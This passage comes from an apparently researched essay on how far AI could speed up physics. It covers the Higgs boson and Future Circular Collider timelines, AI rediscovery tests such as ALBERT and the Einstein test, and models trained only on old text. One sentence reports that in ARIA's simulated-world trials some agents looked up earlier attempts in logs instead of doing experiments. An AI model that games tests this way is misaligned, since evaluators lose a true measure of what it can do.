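| 1964–71 | 7 | Theory, up to 't Hooft's proof that the electroweak theory is renormalisable |
| 1971–84 | 13 | Tests of the electroweak theory at earlier machines |
| 1984–94 | 10 | Planning the LHC and getting it approved |
| 1994–2008 | 14 | Construction |
| 2008–12 | 4 | Repairs, data-taking and analysis |

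The formula then gives these results.

| What goes faster | By what factor | Overall speed-up | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, 1964–71 | Unlimited | 1.2 | 2005 |
| Construction, 1994–2008 | 2 | 1.2 | 2005 |
| Everything before 1984 | Unlimited | 1.7 | 1992 |
| Everything except construction | 10 | 2.8 | 1981 |

Building the LHC twice as fast would have saved as much time as doing all the theory instantly. The 1992 estimate overstates how much time faster theory would have saved, because much of the work between 1971 and 1984 was experimental, including the discovery of neutral currents and the W and Z particles. The 1981 date is unrealistic, since nobody then could have made the LHC's magnets or handled its data.

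A different start date changes the numbers only slightly. If we count from Yang and Mills's 1954 paper, theory took 17 of the 58 years, so making it instantaneous would have made the whole process 1.4 times as fast.

### Why the stages don't stay fixed

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that speeding up one leaves the others unchanged. Neither assumption was quite true of the Higgs boson. CERN says it took 25 years to develop and install the LHC's magnets. If that work had started only after the project was approved, it would have ended in about 2019, so engineers must have started roughly a decade before approval.

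Politics also affected how long the stages took. In 1993, after construction had begun, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an 83-kilometre ring in Texas that would have reached about three times the LHC's energy. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, thinks the United States would probably have found the Higgs boson years earlier if it had finished the machine. The LHC was approved 14 months after the cancellation, and CERN had to cut about 800 permanent staff to help pay for it. Much of the forty-eight years therefore depended on budgets, which neither theorists nor AI systems controlled.

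Better theory could also have made the experiment easier, which is the main reason to think the formula underestimates theory's value. CERN's previous collider, LEP, occupied the same tunnel until 2000 and collided electrons with their antiparticles at up to 209 GeV (billion electronvolts). Its best chance of making a Higgs boson was to produce one together with a Z particle, which takes about 91 + 125 = 216 GeV. Nobody knew how close LEP was, because the Standard Model does not predict the Higgs boson's mass. A convincing prediction of 125 GeV would have given CERN a strong reason to upgrade LEP, and the discovery might have come about a decade sooner. But no theorist had such a prediction, and the information needed to make one may not have existed.

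### The next collider

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a 91-kilometre ring under France and Switzerland. Its first stage, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles to study the Higgs boson and other known particles very precisely. A proton collider, the FCC-hh, could later use the same tunnel.

On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, adopted a strategy with the FCC-ee as the preferred next flagship collider, but it has not approved construction (CERN, 2026). The timetable below combines dates from CERN's dossier for the French public debate, *Projet du futur collisionneur circulaire* (2026), and CERN's project page.

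| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Council decides whether to build | 2028 at the earliest |
| Construction starts, if France and Switzerland give planning permission | Early 2030s |
| Installation of the machine | 2038–2046 |
| FCC-ee starts | Late 2040s |
| FCC-hh starts | 2070s, provisionally |

The FCC-ee would cost 15 billion Swiss francs, or about €16 billion. Private donors have pledged €860 million, but CERN still needs a full funding plan. *CERN* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that Germany, CERN's largest funder, has previously expressed doubts about the cost, and that the director-general, Mark Thomson, was visiting European capitals in October to win support. The French public debate closed on 1 October. Swissinfo's *Geneva campaigners demand local say on Future Circular Collider* reports that campaigners in Geneva are collecting signatures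 for a constitutional change that would give residents an advisory vote.

Suppose an AI system writes down a theory in 2027 that only the FCC-hh can test, and that physicists working alone would take until 2060 to find it. The first test comes in the 2070s either way, because the collider would be built on the same schedule. The AI system saves thirty-three years on the theory but doesn't bring confirmation any sooner. Even the bottleneck formula is too optimistic in this case, since it counts every year saved on theory as a year saved on the whole project.

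An early theory could also persuade governments to pay for the machine sooner. In its 2024 planning slides, CERN gave 2048 and 2074 for the two stages and noted that more resources could accelerate the schedule (CERN). Physicists argued for the LHC in much the same way, pointing to a specific particle it could look for. The FCC has no comparable target, and a theory that supplied one would be very useful even if nobody could test it for decades.

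### The Planck energy

Quantum gravity faces a much larger gap between theory and experiment. Physicists expect its effects to become strong near the Planck energy, and a rough calculation shows why. A particle with energy E has a quantum wavelength of about ħc/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The same energy has a Schwarzschild radius of 2GE/c⁴. As E grows, the wavelength shrinks and the Schwarzschild radius grows. They meet when E is roughly:

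E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV

(A TeV is 1,000 GeV, and the usual definition drops a factor of √2.) At this energy, a particle is about the size of a black hole with the same energy, so describing it requires both quantum mechanics and general relativity.

The LHC's collision energy is 13.6 TeV (Superinteressante, *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo*, 2026), and the Planck energy is about 10¹⁵ times higher. The FCC-hh would reach around 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. With magnets like the LHC's, a ring's size grows in proportion to its energy, so a Planck-energy collider would be about 2,500 light years around. A ring the size of the Earth's orbit would be 26 million times too small.

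No plausible engineering progress could close a gap like that, with or without AI. If physicists ever confirm a theory of quantum gravity, they will probably do it indirectly, through an effect that is tiny at accessible energies but builds up or leaves a trace.

### Can thought replace data?

Some writers think that a sufficiently intelligent system would need far less new evidence than physicists have needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued this in two essays from 2008. In *That Alien Message*, a human race much cleverer than ours receives a few images from another universe, years apart, and works out that universe's physics by thinking hard between images. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more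 likely.

*Einstein's Speed* explains how this might be possible. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein studied the laws physicists already had, noticed what kind of laws they were, and asked what law of gravity would be of the same kind, rather than starting from the motions of planets and looking for an equation to fit them. This let him use evidence about electricity and light as evidence about gravity.

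The argument has some mathematics behind it. Picking one theory out of a hundred million takes about 27 yes-or-no answers, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits. But data help to choose between two theories only if the theories disagree about them. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For theories A and B and data D:

P(A|D)/P(B|D) = [P(D|A)/P(D|B)] × [P(A)/P(B)]

The last factor is how plausible A was relative to B before anyone saw the data. The factor before it compares how well A and B predict the data. For an apple falling a few metres, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by far less than one part in a billion. No webcam could detect that difference, so the factor comparing predictions is 1, and the frames don't change how plausible one theory is relative to the other. A superintelligence could still think of general relativity, as Yudkowsky says, but it would need a different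 observation to prefer it to Newton's theory.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. One of his examples is particle physics, where he goes too far in arguing that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Smarter physicists would have learned a great deal from equations they already had. Physicists took more than forty years to see what Schwarzschild's solution implied about black holes, even though they weren't waiting for any experiment.

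Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a more moderate position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much extra intelligence is worth when other things are scarce, and lists five limits:

- the outside world moves at its own speed
- data may be missing
- some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict
- people impose constraints, such as laws and habits
- nobody can break the laws of physics

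The FCC faces most of these limits. Excavating its 6.3 million cubic metres of rock would take about five years, and the schedule depends on twenty-five member states and two planning systems. Amodei uses particle physics as an example of missing data, because physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little collider data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built faster. He also expects intelligence to find ways around some of the limits over time.

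William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more optimistic about the pace of research as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing more than 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. This argument concerns s in the bottleneck formula much more than f, which is small in particle physics. Their claim is about technology in general, so it could be right while particle physics lags far behind. But a century of progress in robotics, tunnelling and magnets would make a collider much quicker to build, and that could matter more for particle physics than any amount of extra theory.

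### What general relativity and the Standard Model suggest

General relativity is the strongest example for Yudkowsky's argument, because a better thinker could have finished it in 1912 with what Einstein already had. They could even have been confident in it before the 1919 eclipse, since Mercury's orbit already counted against rivals such as Nordström's theory.

General relativity relied mostly on data that already existed. Loránd Eötvös's experiments had shown that different materials fall at the same rate to within a few parts in a hundred million. Special relativity rested on decades of work on electricity and light, and the discrepancy of 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit came from more than a century of astronomical records. Einstein later used similar methods to search for a unified theory, but failed. When he began, physicists had not yet identified the strong and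 weak forces, so however well he reasoned, a theory of gravity and electromagnetism would have been incomplete.

Physicists needed experiments at nearly every step in developing the Standard Model. The Yang–Mills idea permits infinitely many theories, each with its own symmetry, and does not determine which one describes nature. No known principle requires matter to include the muon, a heavier copy of the electron that physicists found in cosmic rays in 1936, when no theory needed it. Experimenters also had to discover that the weak force distinguishes left from right, which they did in 1957, find the proton's constituents, and measure the numbers that the model does not predict.

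Still, physicists sometimes got remarkably far from one observation. In 1964 experimenters found that particles called kaons slightly violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. In 1973 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa asked how the electroweak theory could allow this. If quarks come in n pairs, the theory contains this many adjustable quantities that can produce the violation:

(n − 1)(n − 2)/2

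Quarks must come in at least three pairs to produce the complex phase that Kobayashi and Maskawa used to explain CP violation in kaons. Experimenters then had evidence for only three quarks, so the two were proposing three more. Experiments later found all three, the last in 1995. But their paper also considered other explanations, and they could not have known from the kaons alone which was right.

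Many elegant arguments have failed. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a simple theory that unites the strong and electroweak forces. It explained why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's and predicted that protons decay. Detectors built in the 1980s should have recorded these decays but did not. A more intelligent physicist in 1974 might well have found the theory even more convincing.

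String theory and loop quantum gravity predict the same results for every experiment done so far, so under Bayes' rule the choice between them depends only on the prior, which means judgements about consistency and simplicity. Those judgements might be enough. The requirement that gravitons behave consistently leads to Einstein's equations at low energies, and a similar requirement might single out one quantum theory. String theory, however, seems to have an enormous number of solutions, each with different particles and forces. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, a white paper by Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026), lists exploring these solutions among the tasks that current or near-term AI could automate. Finding one that matched the Standard Model would be impressive, but a great many might match it. Physicists also have no measured anomaly against which to test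 a theory of quantum gravity, as Einstein had with Mercury's orbit for general relativity.

### How AI could shorten the experimental part

Experiments take up so much of the time that even modest improvements to them could save more years than large improvements in theory. One option is to design better instruments, as Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari did for gravitational-wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). Their program starts with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts, most of which a good design will not need. It simulates the noise in the detector, adjusts all the settings slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The researchers then remove the parts that contribute nothing.

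Fifty published designs beat a planned upgrade to LIGO in simulation. For some kinds of source, the best would see nearly four times as far as the upgrade, and so survey up to fifty times the volume of space. If that detector can be built, it could detect about once a year an event that the upgrade would detect once in fifty years. Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that an idea from one design might have made LIGO 10–15% more sensitive if its builders had known of it. That would have increased the volume LIGO surveys by a third to a half.

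AI can also help physicists extract more information from each collision. The significance of a signal is roughly the number of signal events divided by the square root of the number of background events that look like it. To get from 3σ to the 5σ they require, physicists can either collect 2.8 times as much data or remove 64% of the background without losing any signal. *Machine learning at the energy and intensity frontiers of particle physics* (2018), by Alexander Radovic and colleagues, estimates how much machine learning helped in early studies of the Higgs boson. It did as much as collecting 51% more data in one search for the Higgs decaying into two photons, and 85% more in a search involving tau particles.

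Newer systems may do better. On 15 October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral AI announced plans for a "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated collisions, to replace some of the specialised programs that identify particles. CERN holds about a million terabytes of LHC data, according to *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026), and expects the volume of collisions to grow tenfold after an upgrade due around 2030. Fleming and colleagues also hope AI agents can work backwards from large datasets to the theories that might have produced them.

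Old data can contain overlooked discoveries, as the 1970 measurement of neutral currents suggests. But reanalysis is limited at the LHC because its detectors can store only a few thousand of the tens of millions of collisions that occur each second, and automatic filters permanently discard the rest. No later AI system can find new particles in collisions that the filters rejected. Better filters could help with future data, and for this task a fast AI system on the detector itself might be more useful than a slower, more capable one elsewhere.

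Routine laboratory work could also speed up. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, expects AI agents with access to instrument controls to take over debugging and simple measurements before they contribute major ideas. This would help small experiments most, because agents at a collider would still have to wait for the beam.

Choosing a different experiment may save the most time. CERN estimates that a linear collider would need 50 years to collect as much data on the Higgs boson as a circular one would collect in 15. CERN is arguing for the circular collider, which it prefers, but the 35-year difference is far more than theorists could have saved on the Higgs boson. A physicist writing for Science 2.0 proposes that AI systems check new theories of gravity for consistency, work out what each predicts, and sort them by the kind of test they need: a laboratory bench experiment,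 a telescope observation, an existing or foreseeable accelerator, a combination of these, or a test that is wholly impractical. Physicists could then start with the theories they can test now.

They have already tested one Planck-scale idea in this way. Some theorists suspected that quantum gravity makes very high-energy light travel slightly slower, by a fraction of about E/E_P. For a 31 GeV photon, that is less than three parts in a billion billion. In 1998 Giovanni Amelino-Camelia and colleagues pointed out that gamma-ray bursts are so far away that this difference could add up to a measurable delay. In May 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope detected a 31 GeV photon from a burst whose light had travelled for about 7 billion years. The suspected slowdown would have delayed the photon by about a second, but it arrived within 0.9 seconds of the start of the burst, which rules out a slowdown of that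 size.

The test took eleven years from proposal to result and used a telescope that NASA was already planning for other reasons, rather than a new accelerator. It excluded only one kind of effect, which neither string theory nor loop quantum gravity firmly predicts. More recent proposals would test in a laboratory whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses. If it can, that would be evidence that gravity is itself quantum. An AI system that found a few more tests like these would speed up quantum gravity research more than one that proposed a hundred more candidate theories.

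## Tests of whether AI can rediscover known physics

Computer programs have been rediscovering laws such as Kepler's since the late 1970s, but only after people had chosen which quantities to compare. In the 2025 and 2026 tests, people still gave the AI much of what had been hard to work out in the original discoveries. Researchers have also trained some language models only on old text, but these are so weak that we can learn little from their failures.

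### Symbolic regression and the choice of variables

Pat Langley, working with Herbert Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a program called BACON that looked for laws in columns of numbers. If two columns rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. If a column stayed constant, BACON reported a law.

These rules lead to Kepler's third law in three steps. Let a be a planet's distance from the Sun and T the length of its year, both relative to the Earth's.

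| Planet | a | T | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (a) and the length of its year (T) rise together, so the program divides them to get a/T. This ratio falls as a rises, so the program multiplies it by a to get a²/T. Because a²/T rises as a/T falls, the program multiplies those two and gets a³/T², which is the same for every planet.

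Kepler looked for a relation between distances and periods for more than twenty years. BACON was quicker partly because it had only two columns to consider, and astronomers cannot observe either of them directly. From the Earth, they see Mars opposite the Sun about every 780 days. To turn that interval S into Mars's year T, they use the Earth's year E:

1/T = 1/E − 1/S

This gives 687 days, but the formula and the distances are both based on the assumption that the planets go round the Sun. If BACON had been given the observed intervals instead (780 days for Mars, 399 for Jupiter, 378 for Saturn), its rules would have failed, because no product of powers of distance and interval is constant. The hard part of the discovery was the Sun-centred model, which Copernicus had published 76 years before Kepler published the law.

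Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, proposes a harder version. The AI gets only the positions of objects in the sky, and has to find Kepler's laws and conclude that the planets orbit the Sun. Yin also proposes a test on vibrating strings, in which the AI must find this equation for the displacement u:

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

The AI is not allowed to know any calculus beforehand. If it is given the two second derivatives, it only has to notice that one is a constant multiple of the other.

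Later programs searched much better but needed the same help. Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson developed at Cornell University, starts with random formulas, keeps those that best fit the data, mutates and combines them, and repeats. In 2009 it found laws of motion in data from a swinging pendulum, as BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2* recounts. It tended to find conservation of energy when Schmidt and Lipson gave it velocities, and equations of motion when they gave it accelerations. AI Feynman later recovered all 100 formulas in its main test set, while Eureqa recovered 71.

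BBC Science Focus suggests that an AI could find E = mc² in a simulated world where objects seem to get heavier as they speed up. Einstein didn't have data that clean. In 1906 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann reported that his measurements of fast electrons contradicted Einstein's formula and agreed better with Max Abraham's rival formula. A program that ranked formulas by how well they fitted Kaufmann's results would have chosen Abraham's. Einstein kept his theory, and later experiments supported it.

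### Sorting the particles

By the early 1960s experimenters had found dozens of hadrons, the particles that feel the strong force. Hadrons are either baryons, such as the proton, or mesons, such as the pion. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman arranged them into families using a mathematical symmetry called SU(3), a scheme Gell-Mann named the Eightfold Way.

*Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI* (Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo, 2025) tested whether standard pattern-finding software could recover these families without being told about the symmetry. The *Journal of High Energy Physics* has since published the study, according to WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026). WAM describes the input as data from discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s. Most of the hadrons were discovered then, but the numbers come from far more precise modern tables.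 The main run, supposedly limited to particles known before 1960, includes the omega-minus (found in 1964) and the tau lepton (1975).

The software used each particle's mass, lifetime and spin to draw a two-dimensional map that placed similar particles close together. A method called K-means then sorted the particles into five groups by their positions on the map, a number the researchers had chosen. The groups roughly matched four families of the Eightfold Way and one of light leptons.

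This is less impressive than it sounds, because the four families have spins of 0, ½, 1 and 3/2, so sorting the hadrons by spin alone would separate them. To address this, Abdelhaq and colleagues added the leptons, which also have spin ½, and the software kept them separate from the baryons of that spin. Mass and lifetime therefore did matter, but physicists in 1960 could already tell an electron from a proton. A second method, which did not need the number of groups in advance, also found smaller families, such as the proton and neutron.

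Their result on decays is better. They gave the software a table of ones and zeros showing which particles appear in each particle's chain of decays. The software separated baryons, antibaryons and mesons, because a baryon's chain always ends in a proton or neutron. In effect, it had found a conserved quantity, baryon number, that was not in the table. After picking out the lightest particle at each spin, they also found that the spin of excited baryons rises linearly with the square of their mass.

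Gell-Mann's scheme went further because it had places that no known particle filled. It required an eighth light meson, which experimenters found in 1961, according to *The Eightfold Way* (2001). It also required a family of ten particles, of which physicists knew nine. In modern figures, the average masses of the family's first three levels are about 1,232, 1,384 and 1,533 MeV, so another step of about 150 MeV puts the missing particle near 1,680 MeV. Gell-Mann predicted its spin, charge and mass in 1962, and experimenters at Brookhaven found it two years later at 1,672 MeV, according to *Classifying chemical elements and particles*.

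That particle was the omega-minus, which was included in the clustering software's input. Clustering can only group the particles in its input, so it could not have predicted a missing one. Abdelhaq and colleagues acknowledge that they did not connect the groups to a symmetry or rediscover quarks, which Gell-Mann and George Zweig proposed in 1964 to explain the families.

### Completing the Standard Model

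A program called ALBERT can propose particles that are missing from its data. Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, built it to write down whole quantum field theories. It is a small neural network of the same general type as an LLM, with 25 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. It has never processed a physics text. They trained it first on 100,000 random theories, written in a formal language of about 200 symbols, and then in a loop:

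1. ALBERT writes a group of candidate theories, while a set of grammar rules blocks any symbol that would make a theory ill-formed.
2. The researchers' software checks each theory for mathematical consistency, and for charged particles so light that experimenters would already have seen them.
3. For the theories that pass, standard physics programs calculate the mass of the W particle and compare it with the measured value.
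4. The training method adjusts the network to make theories like the best ones more likely, and the loop starts again.

Alexander and colleagues gave ALBERT the symmetry group of the Standard Model and the charges and masses of the particles known before 1990. They left out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. They judged the theories by a single measurement, the W mass of 80.447 ± 0.042 GeV. After 320 candidates, ALBERT had found six different acceptable theories, all containing a quark with the top's charges. The whole process took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

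A short sum shows how consistency can reveal a missing quark. In the Standard Model, the electric charges in each generation of matter particles have to add up to zero, counting each quark three times because it comes in three "colours". Otherwise quantum effects break the symmetry that the theory rests on. Without the top, the third generation gives:

tau (−1) + tau neutrino (0) + bottom quark 3 × (−1/3) = −2

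The missing quark therefore has to contribute +2, so its charge must be +2/3. Physicists used this argument after finding the bottom quark in 1977, and it was one reason they kept looking for the top quark until they found it in 1995.

ALBERT's estimates of particle masses are less convincing. Its best fits gave 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV for the top quark and 146.9 ± 17.4 GeV for the Higgs boson, while the measured values are 172.5 and 125.2 GeV. A heavier top quark raises the predicted W mass and a heavier Higgs lowers it, so many pairs of masses fit a single measurement of the W mass equally well. The quoted ranges show how much the best fit varied over 100 runs of a search program, and they probably depend partly on the range of masses the program searched.

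The setting also departs somewhat from history. Nobody had this measurement in 1990, because CERN's LEP collider could not produce pairs of W particles until an upgrade in 1996, a year after the discovery of the top quark.

ALBERT's biggest advantage was that it started with the right symmetry group. Its formal language also allows only renormalisable theories. The long delays in the history of the Standard Model came before physicists had that group, had applied it to the right forces and knew that the theory was renormalisable. Alexander and colleagues estimate that there were more than 10⁵⁰ possible theories, but ALBERT needed only 320 attempts, which suggests that the consistency rules did most to narrow the search.

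Physicists could still use a system like this to see which undiscovered particles would explain each new precision measurement. The researchers hope to use about a hundred measurements from the FCC-ee, so that the choice of particles would depend more on the data, but those measurements are decades away.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test at a summit in New Delhi. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he would consider a system that passed to be artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had already suggested testing models on a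 discovery too recent to be in their training data.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle by then. The training text would contain the problem and the first half of the solution. The metric and the field equations would still be hard to find, but a 1906 cutoff would also test whether an AI could notice that there was a problem with gravity.

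*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, 2026) proposes a more general version. A committee picks a breakthrough without telling the developers and assembles everything known before it. The AI may ask for experiments, and experts supply any results that people at the time had or could have got. To pass, the AI has to produce a solution that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The proposal leaves open how many breakthroughs a system has to reproduce and how long it may take.

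Formal equivalence is a poor standard for judging whether an AI has rediscovered special relativity. An AI could match Einstein's formulas without his account of time if it found the right transformations but kept the ether and its "true time", as Poincaré did. Examiners could check for this by asking a question that depends on Einstein's account, such as what happens to a clock that makes a round trip.

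It is also hard to set the problem without giving away part of the answer. Benrimoh and colleagues warn about this, but one of their examples is asking the AI to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this effect in 1905. It is a consequence of special relativity, so asking the AI to explain it reveals that time is not absolute.

Some researchers doubt that today's methods could pass the test. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that generative AI is good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but has no mechanism for inventing explanations. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had few observations to go on. His argument is a reason to run the test, but it can't show what the result would be. So far nobody has had a suitable model to run it on.

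### Models trained only on old text

Ordinary LLMs can't take the Einstein test because their training data already contain relativity. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to get round this by rewriting known discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, but a model may still recognise a famous problem. The alternative is to train a new model only on old text, which three recent projects have attempted.

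| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Words and word fragments in the training text | Past events recalled | Easy school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |

The last two columns come from *A Language Model from 1913*, by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who made TypewriterLM. To test recall, they described events from before each model's cutoff and asked the model what had happened and in which year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern LLM, graded the answers. The science questions are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model about a third the size of Talkie, scored 77.4% on them.

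GPT-1900, by Michael Hla, comes closest to attempting the Einstein test. After general training, Hla trained the model further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. In one version, the model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, the spectrum of heat radiation or radioactive decay. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, this version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

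These problems are closer to quantum theory than to general relativity, and the prompts single out the observations that classical physics couldn't explain. Physicists in 1900 had to work out which of many odd results mattered. Reinforcement learning could also leak modern knowledge, because someone who designs a reward for explaining the photoelectric effect knows the modern explanation.

The cutoff is also looser than the name suggests. The standard GPT-1900's training data includes some later text, according to the card for a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the card for the foundation of the physics reasoning models, describes extra physics texts dating up to 1905. The card for a sister model, *GPT-1905*, says that pre-1905 text covers Planck's early work. That work includes his explanation of the spectrum of heat radiation,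 so a model with those texts may have been trained on the answer to one of its test questions.

Talkie-1930 is the strongest of the three, but its training cutoff is fifteen years too late to test whether it could rediscover general relativity. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, mention Hassabis's challenge and suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. In a simpler test, they showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and asked for new ones. The only correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model inferred something absent from its training data, but this is very far from devising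 a theory of gravity.

Leaks of later information are hard to stop. An earlier version of Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the current one has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to help turn Talkie into a chatbot. Luo's team were stricter and built TypewriterLM's training answers almost entirely from words in the old documents. TypewriterLM still produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the catalogue dates some journals by their first issue and later volumes got into the training data.

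That fault is especially serious for physics, because its discoveries appear in long-running journals, and a single misdated volume could contain the field equations. Luo and colleagues found that at most 0.9% of TypewriterLM's answers about events after its cutoff showed any real knowledge of them. But the model also recalled only about 6% of events from before 1913, which its training text covered far more thoroughly, so it could have been trained on plenty of later text that it cannot repeat when asked.

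The models are weak mainly because there is little old text and much of it is badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on text typed out by people, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion words and word fragments, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, though less text would be available for a model with a 1911 cutoff.

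Very little of this text is physics. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, and nearly all the rest comes from library books, which include some science. Talkie and TypewriterLM were also trained almost entirely on English. Einstein wrote his 1907 and 1911 papers in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published their standard account of the necessary mathematics in French, so a fair test would need training text in all three languages.

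We would therefore learn very little from a failed Einstein test at present. A model that struggles with school science would fail to find general relativity even if LLMs in general could find it. Researchers could get around the shortage of text by training a model's reasoning on artificial mathematics problems, much as ALBERT learned from random theories, but they would have to keep modern physics out of the problems.

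### Invented worlds

Researchers can run these tests on the strongest current models if the laws to be found don't hold in the real world. In mid-2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* tested models on three imaginary worlds with such laws, giving each model five attempts per world. In the first, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push gives a steady speed and everything stops as soon as the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics. In the third, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second.

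The models were not given the laws. In the first two worlds, they received twelve everyday observations, such as that a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it, and had to explain them with as few rules as possible. They also had to avoid words such as "mass", "inertia" and "Newton", even to say that an idea did not apply. A Claude model and a GPT model graded each stage. If they disagreed on more than a quarter of the cases, a person reviewed the disputed ones.

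Overall, the models passed 6 of 15 attempts in the first world, 6 of 15 in the second and none in the third. In the first world they failed for different reasons:

| Model | Passed | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | Lost or distorted a correct rule when restating it precisely |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | Right rules, but repetitive or badly organised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | Went back to the real law, force equals mass times acceleration |

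Gemini's mistake matters most for discovery, which can require giving up assumptions that have always worked, as Einstein had to. Gemini failed to do this in four of five attempts, even with twelve observations against the familiar law. GPT-5.5's failures matter less because its rules were right in all five attempts and failed only on tidiness. The three models passed 9 of 15 attempts if we count only whether the rules were right.

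These worlds are much simpler than ours, and their makers chose observations that point to the answer. Five attempts per model are also too few to rank the models reliably. But the results show that LLMs can sometimes infer a law that contradicts their training data, which is hard to show with real physics.

Answers can also leak in tests that use invented worlds. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, gave AI agents simulated worlds with hidden rules (ARIA, 2026). In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes looked up previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

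### From solved problems to open ones

Benrimoh and colleagues think that a system that can reproduce past discoveries could also make new ones, since the past is the best guide to the future. Yin compares rediscovery to beating an amateur at the board game Go, a sensible step before playing the champion. Both are right that a system that could rediscover general relativity from clean 1911 text would be far better at theory than any system shown so far. Its success would also suggest that AI could shorten delays like the three years Einstein spent on the wrong field equations, when the evidence and the mathematics were already available.

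Success on a rediscovery test would be weaker evidence that AI could solve quantum gravity than that it could solve problems like those in the test. Whoever sets the test knows that the problem has a solution, that the evidence is good enough to find it, and roughly which evidence matters, but nobody knows any of this about quantum gravity.

Examiners also know the right answer already, so they can pick it out from many wrong ones. Suppose a system finds the correct theory once in a hundred attempts. The examiner can select that attempt and report a rediscovery. Physicists working on an open problem would have to check all hundred theories, which would take about two years of work if each took a week. Checking might eliminate most of them, but choosing among the rest could require an experiment that nobody can do.

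A system's ability to judge its own work therefore matters more on open problems than on solved ones, and the models in the invented worlds were bad at it. When an attempt contained an error, they reported none at least two-thirds of the time. Rediscovery tests could measure this ability directly by having the system rank its theories before anyone grades them.

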